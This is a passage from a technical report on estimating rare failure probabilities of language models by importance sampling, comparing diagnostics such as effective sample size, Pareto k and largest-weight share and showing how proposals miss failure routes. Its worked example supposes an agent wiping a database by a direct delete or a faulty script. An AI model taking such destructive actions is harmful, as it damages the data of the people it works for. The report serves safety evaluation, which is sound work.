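The threshold can be turned into a maximum length if we assume that the mismatch within the failure event grows by a constant k nats per token. Then KL(q*‖q_E) = kL for an output of L tokens, and N samples reach the threshold at

L = (ln N − ln(1/r)) / k

With r = 0.5 and k = 0.01, the threshold reaches 1,000 samples at an output length of (6.91 − 0.69)/0.01, or about 620 tokens. Importance sampling loses its advantage over naive Monte Carlo at the length where the threshold reaches 1/μ. For μ = 10⁻⁶, this break-even length is (13.82 − 0.69)/0.01, or about 1,310 tokens.

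| In-event mismatch per token | Length that 1,000 samples support | Break-even length at μ = 10⁻⁶ | Break-even length at μ = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 620 tokens | 1,310 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
| 0.1 nats | 62 tokens | 131 tokens | 200 tokens |

These figures are only illustrative, because real mismatch varies from token to token, but they show that extra sampling helps little. Taking ten times as many samples increases the workable output length by 230 tokens at a mismatch of 0.01 nats per token, and by only 23 tokens at 0.1. The break-even length is greater for rarer failures because naive Monte Carlo needs more samples, but at that length both methods need about 1/μ samples. At μ = 10⁻⁹, an evaluator would normally exhaust the sampling budget long before outputs reached the break-even length.

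At the lengths in the table, the sample size is only in the middle of the theorem's range. A more careful evaluator might want N to exceed the ratio q*/q for about 98% of the base model's failures. If the log ratio is normal, this means log N must be two standard deviations above the mean log ratio. With many small mismatches adding up to 0.01 nats per token, this stricter requirement reduces the length that 1,000 samples support from 620 tokens to about 210. If the evaluator judges by variance instead, 1,000 samples give a relative standard error of 100% at about 310 tokens, and the break-even length at μ = 10⁻⁶ is about 660 tokens.

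Differences in compute per output matter much less. Yang and colleagues found that each importance-sampled output took 1.10 to 1.14 times as much compute as a naive one, not counting the compute used to train the proposal. At 0.01 nats per token, using 10% more compute per output moves the break-even point only about ten tokens earlier.

### When extra tokens cost little

Bickel and colleagues' effective dimension can stay finite as the number of coordinates grows. Agapiou and colleagues apply the same idea to Gaussian problems of inferring an unknown quantity from noisy measurements, with the prior distribution as the proposal. They call it an intrinsic dimension, to distinguish it from the nominal dimension, which is the number of coordinates. They also add a second version that caps each direction's contribution at one.

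The two versions are either both finite or both infinite. If they are finite, the target has a density relative to the proposal even with infinitely many coordinates, so the weights remain well defined. This matters in fields such as weather forecasting, where the nominal dimension can be around a billion.

An example from Chatterjee and Diaconis is closer to text because the proposal builds a sequence one step at a time. The target is the uniform distribution over paths from one corner of an n-by-n grid to the opposite corner, moving only up or right. The proposal chooses between up and right with equal probability until the path meets the top or right edge, after which only one route remains. Paths that meet an edge at the same step are equally likely under each distribution, so a path's weight depends only on that step. The threshold is about √(πn)/4 samples, and the fluctuation of the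 log ratio does not grow with n. For paths of 2,000 steps (n = 1,000), the threshold is about 14 samples.

For a language model, the corresponding quantity is KL(q*‖q_E) over the whole output. If the altered model generates only the first part of the output, as in Angell and colleagues' switching method, the constant-mismatch calculation applies only up to the switch, but r may fall.

### How large is the mismatch in real models?

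The most obvious measurement is the average KL divergence per token between the altered model and the base model. Yang and colleagues compute it at every training step and use it as a penalty. But KL(q‖p) also increases when the altered model makes failures common, which doesn't make the weights uneven. With μ = 10⁻⁹ and r = 0.5, a proposal that kept the base model's relative probabilities both inside and outside the failure event would still have KL(q‖p) of about 9.7 nats. Over 50 tokens that is 0.19 nats per token, even though the in-event mismatch is zero.

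Experiments by Angell and colleagues give some indirect evidence about the in-event part. They report matching brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, including for failure probabilities around 10⁻⁴. If this gain reflects the KL threshold, D was 2.3 to 3.0 nats below naive Monte Carlo's 9.2 nats. A proposal that failed half the time would then have had 5.5 to 6.2 nats of in-event mismatch over a whole response. This inference is rough, and we can't tell from it how the mismatch was spread over the tokens.

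Yang and colleagues adjust their training so that the in-event ESS is about 10% of the number of failures in each batch. If the same ratio held for the full distribution, 1 + χ²(q*‖q_E) would be about 10, and the in-event KL divergence could be at most about ln 10, or 2.3 nats. For a 50-token output, that is an average of at most about 0.046 nats per token.

The required sample sizes suggest a larger mismatch for at least some events. The accuracy target was for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference probability. If the in-event ESS ratio were 10% and at least one in ten of the proposal's samples were failures, a standard bound for sums of non-negative terms implies that about 750 samples would be enough. For GPT-2 Small at 50 tokens, with failure probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the ten events required about 1,100 samples on average.

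Their results at different lengths offer another rough check. Failures in the same range of probabilities needed an average of about 350 samples at 10 tokens, 255 at 30 tokens and 1,100 at 50 tokens. If in-event mismatch caused the whole increase, the mismatch would be 0.03 nats per token between 10 and 50 tokens, or 0.07 between 30 and 50. At those rates, with r = 0.5, 1,000 samples would reach the threshold between 85 and 215 tokens. These rates are very uncertain, because the number of samples needed fell before it rose and the target tokens were different at each length. They also come from a model of about 120 million parameters and failures defined by a single token. Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion parameters, already needed about 1,450 samples at 10 tokens.

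## Which diagnostics detect collapsed weights?

The sample sizes above depend on how much the proposal's failures differ from the base model's, which an evaluator can't calculate without already knowing how the base model fails. Chatterjee and Diaconis concede this about their own threshold. After a run, the evaluator has a list of outputs, each with a weight and a record of whether it failed, and several statistics calculated from that list can reveal a collapse. Most come from Bayesian statistics, where the usual goal is to approximate a whole distribution, so they need some adapting before they are useful for rare failures.

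### Where effective sample size comes from

The standard diagnostic is the effective sample size (ESS) from the two-token example:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) trace this diagnostic to a 1992 technical report by Augustine Kong and a 1994 paper on missing data by Kong, Liu and Wong. They guess that thousands of publications have used it since.

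Kong started from a different quantity. Take a self-normalised estimate based on N draws from the proposal, and compare its variance with that of a simple average over N draws from the target:

true ESS = N · Var(average over target draws) / Var(self-normalised estimate)

If 1,000 weighted draws had a true ESS of 50, then 50 draws from the target itself would have given the same variance. An evaluator can rarely compute either variance, so Kong approximated the ratio. The result depends only on the variance of the weights, which for language models is the chi-square divergence between the base model and the proposal:

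ESS ≈ N / (1 + χ²(p‖q))

The denominator is the mean squared weight, which Agapiou and colleagues treat as the main factor in how many samples importance sampling needs. Replacing the mean and mean square of the weights with their sample averages gives the formula at the top. Elvira and colleagues looked for a published derivation of this step and found only a blog post that one of them had written.

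They also reconstruct the derivation of the approximation and doubt that the approximation is even reasonable. The derivation ignores the bias of the self-normalised estimator, which can be large in small samples. It approximates the variance of a ratio by a Taylor expansion, then uses a second expansion and drops the remainder. It also assumes that the weights average one, which is true for language models but not in most Bayesian problems. Kong, Liu and Wong admitted that nothing guarantees a small remainder. They liked the result because it doesn't depend on the function being averaged, so the same number applies to every function.

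For a failure estimate, that convenience is the main problem. The variance of the plain estimator is exactly

Var(μ̂) = (μ/N) · ( E_p[w | failure] − μ )

where E_p[w | failure] is the average weight over the base model's failures. Kong's approximation, which was for the self-normalised estimator, uses the average weight over all the base model's outputs, and nearly all of those are harmless.

When μ = 10⁻⁶, the earlier proposal fails half the time and gives every failure a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶. If the harmless outputs also keep their proportions, each has a weight of about 2, and the ESS of 1,000 draws is about 500. But if we apply Kong's original definition to the plain estimator, the same 1,000 draws are equivalent to a billion draws from the base model.

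The ESS formula always gives a value between 1 and the number of samples, N, but the true ESS can fall outside that range. It can exceed N when the proposal suits the quantity being estimated, and it is zero when the estimator has infinite variance. Elvira and colleagues compared the formula with the true ESS in some small examples. When they shifted a normal proposal away from a normal target and estimated the target's mean, the formula was always too high, and the error grew with the shift. When they moderately widened the proposal instead, the true ESS rose above N with 16 or 256 samples. A low ESS from the formula therefore doesn't prove that an estimate is bad, although many practitioners assume it does.

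Their rare-event example is closer to the problem in this report. The target and the proposal are the same standard normal distribution, and the event is a draw further than α from zero. Every weight is 1, so ESS equals N for every α, while the relative error grows without limit as α increases. At α = 5, the event's probability is about 6 × 10⁻⁷, so a batch of 10,000 draws would have an ESS of 10,000 and almost certainly contain no events.

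ESS also doesn't measure whether the outputs differ from each other. Methods that resample partway through, often when ESS falls below some fraction of N, reset all the weights to the same value. ESS then returns to N, even if the batch consists of N copies of one output.

### ESS within the failure event

The remedy is to leave out the harmless samples:

in-event ESS = (Σ wᵢ Φ(yᵢ))² / Σ wᵢ² Φ(yᵢ)

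Elvira and colleagues propose a general version that multiplies each weight by the value of the function, which reduces to this formula when the function is the failure indicator Φ. Beh and colleagues arrive at equivalent weights from the theory of rare events. They write μ̂/μ as the average of q*(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ) and call this ratio, not p/q, the key object of interest. The two ratios differ only by the factor Φ/μ, and μ cancels in the formula above. In-event ESS is therefore ordinary ESS with the base model's distribution over failures as the target. In large samples, it approaches the number of sampled failures divided by 1 + χ²(q*‖q_E).

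In naive Monte Carlo, every weight is 1 and in-event ESS is simply the number of failures. For any other proposal, it has an exact relation to the relative standard error that an evaluator would calculate from the same batch:

estimated relative standard error = √( 1/(in-event ESS) − 1/N )

An in-event ESS of 100 corresponds to a relative standard error of at most 10%, as do 100 failures in naive Monte Carlo.

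Suppose a run of 1,000 draws produces 400 failures, of which 399 have weight 10⁻⁶ and one has weight 10⁻³. The failure weights add up to 0.001399, so the estimate is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. The sum of their squares is about 10⁻⁶, nearly all of it from the one heavy output. In-event ESS is therefore 0.001399² / 10⁻⁶, or about 2. The heavy output accounts for 71% of the estimate, and the relative standard error is also about 71%. Reporting only the count of 400 failures would greatly overstate the estimate's precision.

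ESS over all 1,000 draws would not reveal the problem. If the 600 harmless outputs each had weight 1.67, the weights would average one, as they should, and ESS would be 600. The failures contribute about a millionth of the total weight, so they have no visible effect on ESS, however uneven their weights are.

Overall ESS can also suggest total collapse when the failure estimate is nearly perfect. Suppose a proposal fails 99.9% of the time but keeps the right relative probabilities among failures and among harmless outputs. With μ = 10⁻⁶, each failure has a weight of about 10⁻⁶ and each harmless output has a weight of about 1,000. A batch with 999 failures and one harmless output then has an overall ESS of about 1, but an in-event ESS of 999.

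The overall figure is useful only early in training, when the proposal produces few or no failures. As they tune their proposal, Yang and colleagues first check the weights over the full batch, then switch to the weights within the event once failures become frequent enough.

### Why a small standard error is weak evidence

Because of the relation above, in-event ESS contains the same information as the standard error and has the same weakness. If the example run had stopped just before the heavy output arrived, the estimate would have been 4.0 × 10⁻⁷, less than a third of the full run's estimate. It would also have looked far more precise, with an in-event ESS of 399 and a relative standard error of about 4%.

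Chatterjee and Diaconis argue against using the empirical variance, which is estimated from the same draws, to decide when to stop sampling. Suppose an evaluator stops once the empirical variance falls below a tolerance ε. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that at some sample size, which depends only on ε, the variance passes this test with probability at least 1 − 4ε. That sample size is the same for every target, every proposal and every function whose mean square under the target is at most one. The number of samples needed for a good estimate can be arbitrarily large, so passing the test doesn't show that the estimate has converged. The theorem matters only in principle, because their bound on the sample size is about 2 × 10³⁰³ for ε = 0.1.

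They demonstrate the problem with a case that resembles a 100-token output. The proposal makes 100 independent choices with probability 0.5 each, and the target makes them with probability 0.7. The goal is to estimate the average weight, whose true value is 1. This takes about 3,700 draws by the KL criterion and about 2.8 million by the variance criterion. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small at every sample size from one to a million, including sizes where the actual error showed that the estimate had not converged.

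A small empirical variance is necessary but not sufficient for a good estimate. The theorem concerns the absolute variance, and Chatterjee and Diaconis say they have no proof for self-normalised versions, which include both kinds of ESS. Still, in both cases the proposal rarely produces the samples that would raise the variance.

A low in-event ESS is good evidence that the failure estimate is imprecise, but a high one is much weaker evidence that the estimate is sound.

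### The largest weight's share

Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest a diagnostic that isn't itself an importance-sampling estimate of anything. It is the heaviest sample's share of the total weight, the same quantity as in the collapse theorems. For a failure estimate, the evaluator would include only the failures:

share = max wᵢΦ(yᵢ) / Σ wᵢΦ(yᵢ)

They average this share over repeated batches of the same size and accept the sample size if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. In the example with 400 failures, the share is 0.71. Over all 1,000 draws it would be 0.0017, well below the threshold, so this diagnostic too has to be computed over the failures alone.

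They give roughly this argument for why the share stays large when there are too few samples. If N is well below the threshold e^D, most of the target's probability belongs to outputs with larger ratios than any in the batch. Among the ratios small enough to appear, the largest contribute most of the sum because they are closest to where the target's probability lies, so the top sample accounts for a substantial part of the total. They prove this for a class of models from statistical physics, under extra conditions. They also prove the converse in general, showing that the expected share must be small if the average weight is reliably close to one, but the bound in that proof is too loose for practical use.

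In the example with 100 choices, the share was clearly large in small samples and changed smoothly with sample size, unlike the estimated standard deviation. They also tried it on Donald Knuth's problem of counting the paths across a 10-by-10 grid that never cross themselves. Knuth built each path one step at a time, so its weight was a product of factors, as with text. The average share was above 0.2 at 1,000 paths, began to fall appreciably around 10,000 and was tiny at 100,000.

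If the heaviest failure holds a share m of the total, in-event ESS lies between 1/m and 1/m². A share of 1% therefore guarantees an in-event ESS of at least 100. But when in-event ESS is 100, one output can still hold nearly 10% of the estimate.

The repetition takes a lot of compute. Chatterjee and Diaconis used 500 batches for each sample size in the example with 100 choices, and 500 batches of 1,000 language model outputs would be half a million outputs. Dividing one run of 10,000 outputs into ten batches and averaging their shares takes less compute, but it gives the average share for 1,000 outputs, not 10,000. The share from a single batch can vary greatly. In the example with 400 failures, it would have been 0.0025 without the heavy output.

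### The Pareto tail index

Fitting a curve to the heaviest weights is more informative than looking at the largest weight alone, because the curve shows how slowly the tail of their distribution decays. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) introduced a diagnostic of this kind, and the journal version of the same title (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) revised its thresholds. The calculation takes four steps.

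1. Sort the N weights and keep the M largest, where M is the smaller of 0.2N and 3√N, rounded down. For 1,000 draws this is 94, and for 10,000 it is 300.
2. Take the next weight down as a cut-off and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the weights above it. This is a standard family of curves for the tails of distributions, with one parameter for scale and another, k, for shape.
3. Read off the estimate of k. For positive k, the chance of a weight above x falls off roughly as x^(−1/k), so a larger k means a heavier tail.
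4. Compare k with the threshold for that sample size, which is 1 − 1/log₁₀(N) or 0.7, whichever is smaller.

If k is below 0.5, the weights have finite variance and the usual theory of standard errors applies. Between 0.5 and 1, the mean is finite but the variance isn't. At 1 or above, the fitted tail has no finite mean either. The 2015 paper reports that importance sampling was very stable when k was below about 1/3 and impractically slow to converge when k was above 0.7. It uses the 0.7 limit at every sample size.

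The newer threshold is stricter for small samples. It is 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.7 from about 2,000 upwards. It comes from a rule of thumb for the number of draws that a given k requires:

N ≈ 10^(1/(1 − k))

The number of draws needed is 100 at k = 0.5, about 2,200 at 0.7, 100,000 at 0.8 and ten billion at 0.9. Even at k = 0.7, halving the error takes about ten times as many draws, compared with four times under ordinary conditions.

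These rules assume that the evaluator also smooths the weights by replacing the M largest with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted curve, capped at the largest original weight. Smoothing reduces the variance but adds some bias. Above k = 0.7, bias makes up most of the error and the standard error doesn't reflect it, so Vehtari and colleagues keep the limit at 0.7 even for very large samples. The plain estimator μ̂ uses the original weights and needs more draws than the smoothed one once k exceeds 0.5, so a threshold of 0.7 is lenient for an evaluator who reports μ̂.

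Fitting an infinite tail to a language model's weights can still be reasonable even though a length limit gives them a maximum and a finite variance. Vehtari and colleagues argue that the maximum makes no practical difference when it is far beyond anything in the sample. They drew 10,000 samples from a heavy-tailed proposal for a normal target and raised the number of dimensions from 1 to 1,024. The weights always had an upper limit, which was about 2 × 10⁷⁷ at 1,024 dimensions. By 128 dimensions, only a few samples had weights that were not practically zero. By 512, the error was shrinking only as the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it would have taken 16 times as many draws. The fitted k rose past 0.7 as the estimates deteriorated.

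Output length should have a similar effect. In the two-token example, a normal approximation to the log weights suggests that, with 10,000 draws, k would pass 0.7 at roughly 200 to 300 tokens. The KL threshold doesn't reach 10,000 samples until about 930 tokens, but it is only the middle of a wide range, so the earlier warning seems appropriate.

Like ESS, k can describe either the whole distribution or the failures. Vehtari and colleagues recommend an additional fit to the product of each weight and the function's value, here wᵢΦ(yᵢ). In the 2015 version, they suggest instead multiplying each weight by √(1 + Φ²) when the function can be zero. That formula doesn't suit rare failures because it increases their weights by only 41% and leaves the harmless outputs' weights unchanged, so in most runs the M largest values would all belong to harmless outputs.

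A simple alternative is to fit the curve to the failures alone and use their number as the sample size. With 400 failures, M would be 60 and the threshold about 0.62. With only 20 failures, M would be 4, which is far too few to estimate the shape of a tail.

Pareto k also works best when the largest weights fall off gradually. In the example with 400 failures, 59 of the 60 largest weights are identical and the other is a thousand times heavier, so there is no tail to fit. Something similar could happen with real outputs if most failures follow one route and a single sample follows another. The largest weight's share of the total would then show the problem immediately.

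### Do the weights average one?

An evaluator can check the average weight against its expected value, which is exactly 1 if the proposal can produce every output that the base model can. This average is taken over all draws, including harmless ones. An average far from 1 means that something is wrong, though not necessarily with the failure estimate.

One cause is too few samples. When N is well below exp(KL(p‖q)), the theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis implies that the average is usually well below 1, provided the log weights don't vary too much around their mean. The check can also help locate the length at which coverage becomes inadequate, because the weight of the first t tokens has an expected value of 1 for every t. An evaluator can plot the average of these partial weights against t, using the final weight for outputs that have already ended. In the two-token example with 10,000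 draws, the average would be within a few percent of 1 at 50 tokens, but less than 0.05 in most batches at 2,000 tokens.

Mistakes in the calculation can also move the average weight away from 1. If the average is below 1 even for short outputs, and more draws don't raise it, the proposal's decoding settings may rule out some of the base model's outputs. If the average stays above 1, that suggests the evaluator is using the wrong probabilities, for example because the software sampled at one temperature and calculated the weights at another. These mistakes can also distort the failure estimate.

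The check can also fail when the estimate is excellent. Under the perfect proposal q*, every weight is μ, so with μ = 10⁻⁶ the average weight is 10⁻⁶ in every batch. For the proposal that produces failures 99.9% of the time, the average varies between batches. About 37% of batches of 1,000 draws contain no harmless output and have an average weight of about 10⁻⁶. Another 37% contain one and average about 1, and most of the rest average 2 or more. A failed check doesn't affect the plain estimator μ̂ when the missing or excess weight belongs to harmless outputs, as it does here. It would matter for the self-normalised estimator, which divides by the sum of all the weights.

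Passing the check is also weak evidence about rare failures. If the average weight is 1.00 with a standard error of 0.01, the proposal could still miss failures with a total probability of 0.01, which is ten thousand times an estimated failure probability of 10⁻⁶.

The check is more useful for the whole distribution. Chatterjee and Diaconis devised a counterexample to show that the largest share can mislead, and it also illustrates this point. The proposal picks uniformly from, say, a million items, and the target puts just over half of its probability on one of them. That item has a weight of about 500,000, and every other item has a weight of about ½. A batch of 1,000 draws would almost always miss the heavily weighted item. ESS would then be 1,000 and the largest share 0.001, but the average weight would be about ½ instead of 1. If all these items were failures of a language model, their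 average weight would be an estimate of the unknown μ, and the evaluator would have no known value to compare it with.

| Diagnostic | What it computes | What it catches | Usual threshold | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESS over all samples | Squared sum of all weights, divided by the sum of their squares | Uneven weights, mainly among harmless outputs | None agreed for estimates | Whole output distribution |
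| In-event ESS | The same, over failures only | A few failures holding most of the estimate | About 100 for a relative standard error of 10% | Failure estimate |
| Largest weight's share | Heaviest weight divided by the total, ideally averaged over batches | One output determining the result | 0.01 | Failure estimate if calculated over failures, otherwise the whole distribution |
| Pareto k | Shape of a curve fitted to the heaviest weights | Heavy tails and slow convergence | 0.5 at 100 draws, 0.67 at 1,000, 0.7 from about 2,000 | Failure estimate if fitted to failures, otherwise the whole distribution |
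| Mean weight | Average of all weights | Poor coverage of ordinary outputs, and wrong probabilities or decoding settings | 1, within sampling error | Whole output distribution |

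## When do the diagnostics miss a wrong estimate, and what else can catch it?

All five diagnostics use only the outputs that the proposal produced. If the proposal almost never produces the base model's main kind of failure, all five can look excellent even when the estimate is a tenth of the true value.

### A failure with two routes

Suppose an agent can wipe a database by route A, a direct delete command, or route B, a faulty clean-up script. The base model takes route A with probability 10⁻⁶ and route B with probability 9 × 10⁻⁶, so the total failure probability μ is 10⁻⁵. The proposal takes route A with probability 0.5 and route B with probability 10⁻⁵, and it keeps the base model's proportions within each route and among harmless outputs. A failure by route A has weight 10⁻⁶/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶, and a failure by route B has weight 0.9.

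An evaluator draws 1,000 outputs. The chance that none of them takes route B is (1 − 10⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%.

| | Runs without route B | Runs with route B once |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 99% | 1% |
| Estimate | 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Estimate divided by μ | 0.1 | 90 |
| In-event ESS | 500 | 1 |
| Largest weight's share | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| Calculated relative standard error | 3% | 100% |

The average over runs is 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 9 × 10⁻⁴, or about 10⁻⁵, as expected for an unbiased estimator. But the true relative standard error is 900%, and 99% of evaluators would calculate 3%. The other two diagnostics don't help either. Every failure has the same weight, so Pareto k has no tail to fit. The mean weight is 1.00 ± 0.03, and the missing 9 × 10⁻⁶ is far too small to detect there. The diagnostics signal a problem only in the 1% of runs that sample the main route.

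The proposal makes route A 500,000 times as likely as the base model does, but route B only 1.1 times as likely. On a 500-token output, this gap comes from an average difference of only 0.026 nats per token between the two routes, so this kind of under-coverage can easily happen by accident when outputs are long.

### What a high ESS can hide

Researchers who train neural networks to sample from complicated distributions use the term mode collapse when a sampler misses whole regions of its target. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) tests a sampler that covers only one of a target's eight separate clusters. In three runs, ESS was between 98% and 99.6% of the number of samples, although the sampler missed 87% of the target's probability. Trained samplers that reached two of the eight clusters had an ESS of 91% to 97% while missing 78% to 87%. ESS is low when a sampler draws from regions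 where the target has little probability, but in the more dangerous case, where the sampler fits only a small part of the target very well, ESS is high.

*Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (2026) explains that ESS can miss a wrong estimate because a mode absent from the sample cannot lower it. Small batches also bias ESS upwards, according to *Introduction to Normalizing Flows for Lattice Field Theory* (2021).

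Rare-event theory leads to the same conclusion. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) analyses a case where a normal variable counts as a failure in either tail, but the proposal targets only one. The estimate settles near the probability of the covered tail, yet the observed relative error looks small. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) gives a numerical version in which the neglected tail is 84% as likely as the covered one. A run of 1,000 draws almost never reaches the neglected tail, so the estimate is about 46% too low. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which many sampled failures with moderate weights make the sample variance look reliable.

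Yang and colleagues compare two ways of measuring the mismatch from a finite batch. In their toy example, the proposal concentrates on one side of the failure event and under-covers the other. Most batches miss the second side, so estimates of χ²(q*‖q_E) fall far below the true value. Estimates of the reverse KL divergence, KL(q_E‖q*), cluster near their true value because this divergence depends mainly on outputs the proposal produces often.

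The two-route example behaves the same way. The true chi-square divergence is about 40,500, but a batch without route B gives an estimate of zero. The reverse KL divergence is 2.3 nats, nearly all of it from route A, so anyone who knew q* could estimate it correctly from the same batch.

An evaluator doesn't know q*, however. The reverse KL divergence can be written as

KL(q_E‖q*) = E[ln(q_E(y)/p(y))] + ln μ, averaging over the proposal's failures

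and it therefore contains the unknown μ. If the evaluator substitutes the estimate of 10⁻⁶, the reverse KL divergence also comes out as zero. During training this doesn't matter, because ln μ is the same for every proposal, so reverse KL can be a good training penalty without being a test of the final estimate. Yang and colleagues add that the penalty can't recover failures that their training signal consistently neglects.

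They also say that a high ESS ratio in a batch does not guarantee a high population ratio, because failures missing from the batch can make the chi-square divergence arbitrarily large. They therefore treat the observed ratio only as rough feedback during training.

### What a low estimate can support

Since μ̂ is ten times too high in at most one run in ten, an evaluator can say with 90% confidence that μ is above μ̂/10, whatever proposal was used. There is no matching upper limit. In the two-route example, 99% of runs would appear to support the false claim that μ is below 2 × 10⁻⁶.

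A safety claim requires an upper limit on the failure rate, so an estimate of 10⁻⁹ is weak evidence that a model doesn't fail too often, unless evidence from outside the batch shows that the proposal covers the main failures. An estimate of 10⁻³ is still good evidence that the model does fail too often.

Naive Monte Carlo gives an upper limit on the failure probability μ. If none of N outputs from the base model fails, μ is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ or higher this way takes about 300,000 outputs, and ruling out 10⁻⁹ or higher takes about three billion.

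### Brute-force references

An evaluator can test a method on failures that are common enough to measure by naive Monte Carlo. In the two-route example, a million outputs from the base model would contain about ten failures, while the usual importance-sampling estimate implies one. A difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

This check covers only a limited range of probabilities. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with references from 10,000 outputs per request, and they acknowledge that these references are less reliable for very low probabilities. Even ten failures in 10,000 outputs give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. They also excluded requests whose references contained no failures. If μ were 10⁻⁵, about 90% of references would contain none, and the rest would give estimates of at least 10⁻⁴, or ten times the true value.

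The comparison is therefore informative for moderately rare failures but provides almost no evidence about the lowest estimates. One of these was 5 × 10⁻¹², for a request to Phi-4. A reference sample of 10,000 outputs would usually contain no failures even if the true probability were two million times higher.

Larger references lower the limit slowly. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study how often a particular token is a small model's most probable next token on random prompts. Their reference probabilities come from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) model runs. The relative standard error of such a reference is about 5% at a probability of 10⁻⁷ and 48% at 10⁻⁹, where it is based on about four hits. When they removed the events with the fewest reference hits, some close comparisons between methods changed.

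A good result at a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ doesn't show that the same method works at 10⁻⁹. For half its samples to be failures, the proposal has to make failures 5,000 times as likely at 10⁻⁴ and 500 million times as likely at 10⁻⁹. The larger increase leaves much more room for the proposal to favour some routes to failure over others.

### Precise references for token events

For some failures, the base model's own token probabilities give a far better reference. Yang and colleagues use events of the form "token v appears somewhere in the first L tokens". If v appears, it appears for the first time at exactly one position, so the indicator splits into a sum:

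Φ(y) = Σ 1{yₜ = v} · 1{v is not among y₁…yₜ₋₁}, for t = 1 to L

Now fix the tokens before position t. The second factor is then known, and the first equals 1 with probability p(v | y₁…yₜ₋₁), which the model has already computed. Replacing the indicator with that probability leaves the average unchanged, and gives the first-hit estimator:

Φ̂(y) = Σ p(v | y₁…yₜ₋₁) · 1{v is not among y₁…yₜ₋₁}, for t = 1 to L

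The evaluator averages Φ̂ over ordinary outputs from the base model. This requires no proposal or importance weights, so weight collapse can't occur. Every output contributes a positive amount, whether or not it contains v. If v had probability 10⁻¹⁰ at each of 50 positions, every output would contribute almost exactly 5 × 10⁻⁹, while naive Monte Carlo would need 200 million outputs on average for the token to appear once. The same outputs provide reference values for every other token in the vocabulary.

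For GPT-2 Small at 50 tokens, the rarest event that Yang and colleagues report had a reference probability of 3.97 × 10⁻⁹, estimated from 1,024,000 outputs with a relative standard error of 0.74%. Naive Monte Carlo would have needed more than four trillion outputs to reach the same precision.

The method is less precise when the failure depends on an unusual beginning. For events that require three tokens in a set order, an output contributes to the estimate only after the first two have appeared. The rarest of these events had a probability of 1.25 × 10⁻⁶, about 300 times that of the rarest single-token event, but its estimate had a relative standard error of 7% with 512,000 outputs. A single token that the model uses only after a rare phrase could cause the same problem, and the calculated standard error could then be too small.

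The larger limit is that the first-hit estimator only works for failures that can be determined from next-token probabilities, which excludes failures that a judge identifies by reading the whole answer. The estimator can still be used to test an importance-sampling method before applying that method to a judged failure. It works at any length, so an evaluator who plans to measure 500-token answers can run the test at 500 tokens. A method that fails to estimate single-token failures at that length is unlikely to do better on subtler ones, but passing the test doesn't guarantee that it will work on them.

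### Repeated runs and different proposals

Repeating a run with the same proposal is the most obvious check, but it is one of the weakest. In the two-route example, ten runs of 1,000 draws would all give 10⁻⁶ about 90% of the time. Even a hundred runs would all miss route B 37% of the time.

Parulekar and Liu found that repeated runs can agree closely and still be wrong. They ran two methods five times each on 264 events. The first was a splitting method, which reaches a rare event through a series of easier thresholds. The second was Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), which recombines parts of the model's internal activations. Within each test setting, the typical spread between runs was at most 0.1 orders of magnitude, while the errors varied across events by 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variance. Neither method is importance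 sampling with an altered model, and their errors come largely from approximations about the activations. But repeating an importance sampling run also won't reveal a route to the event that the proposal neglects.

Repeated runs are useful when one gives a far higher estimate than the rest, because this shows that the proposal needs to be rebuilt. In the two-route example, discarding the high run as an outlier or reporting the median would remove the only evidence of route B. However, the high run isn't a good estimate by itself.

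A stronger check is to compare the estimate with one from a second proposal, built in a different way. If the second proposal gave route B a probability of 0.5 and neglected route A, its estimate would usually be 9 × 10⁻⁶. The two estimates would differ by a factor of nine, although each had a calculated error of around 3%. The higher one is usually closer to the truth, because large overestimates are rare.

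The evaluator can then combine the proposals by choosing one at random before each output and using it for the whole output. With k proposals chosen equally often, the combined probability of an output is

q_mix(y) = (q₁(y) + … + q_k(y)) / k

This is at least q_j(y)/k for every proposal j, so each output's weight is at most k times its weight under the best proposal for that output. In the two-route example, an estimate from 1,000 draws from the half-and-half combination would have a relative standard error of about 5%, compared with 900% for the original proposal.

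*An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) proves a related result for sequences of n independent symbols. If a proposal targets one route, the relative variance on any sufficiently different route grows exponentially with n. Estimates from a mixture with one component per route stayed within 2% of the exact answer at every n the paper computed.

Someone still has to know the routes to failure or find them by trying varied methods. Two proposals trained on the same example failures, or steered in the same direction, may miss the same routes, in which case their agreement is only weak evidence that the estimate is right.

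### Failures that the proposal didn't generate

The quickest way to expose under-coverage is to examine failures that came from somewhere other than the sampler. *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) distinguishes two ways to calculate ESS. ESS calculated from the sampler's own outputs is insensitive to missing modes, but ESS calculated on samples from the target can detect them. For a failure estimate, the target samples are failures that the base model produced.

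The evaluator scores each of these failures under both models and averages the weights. The relative variance of an estimate from N draws is then about

(average weight of the base model's failures / μ − 1) / N

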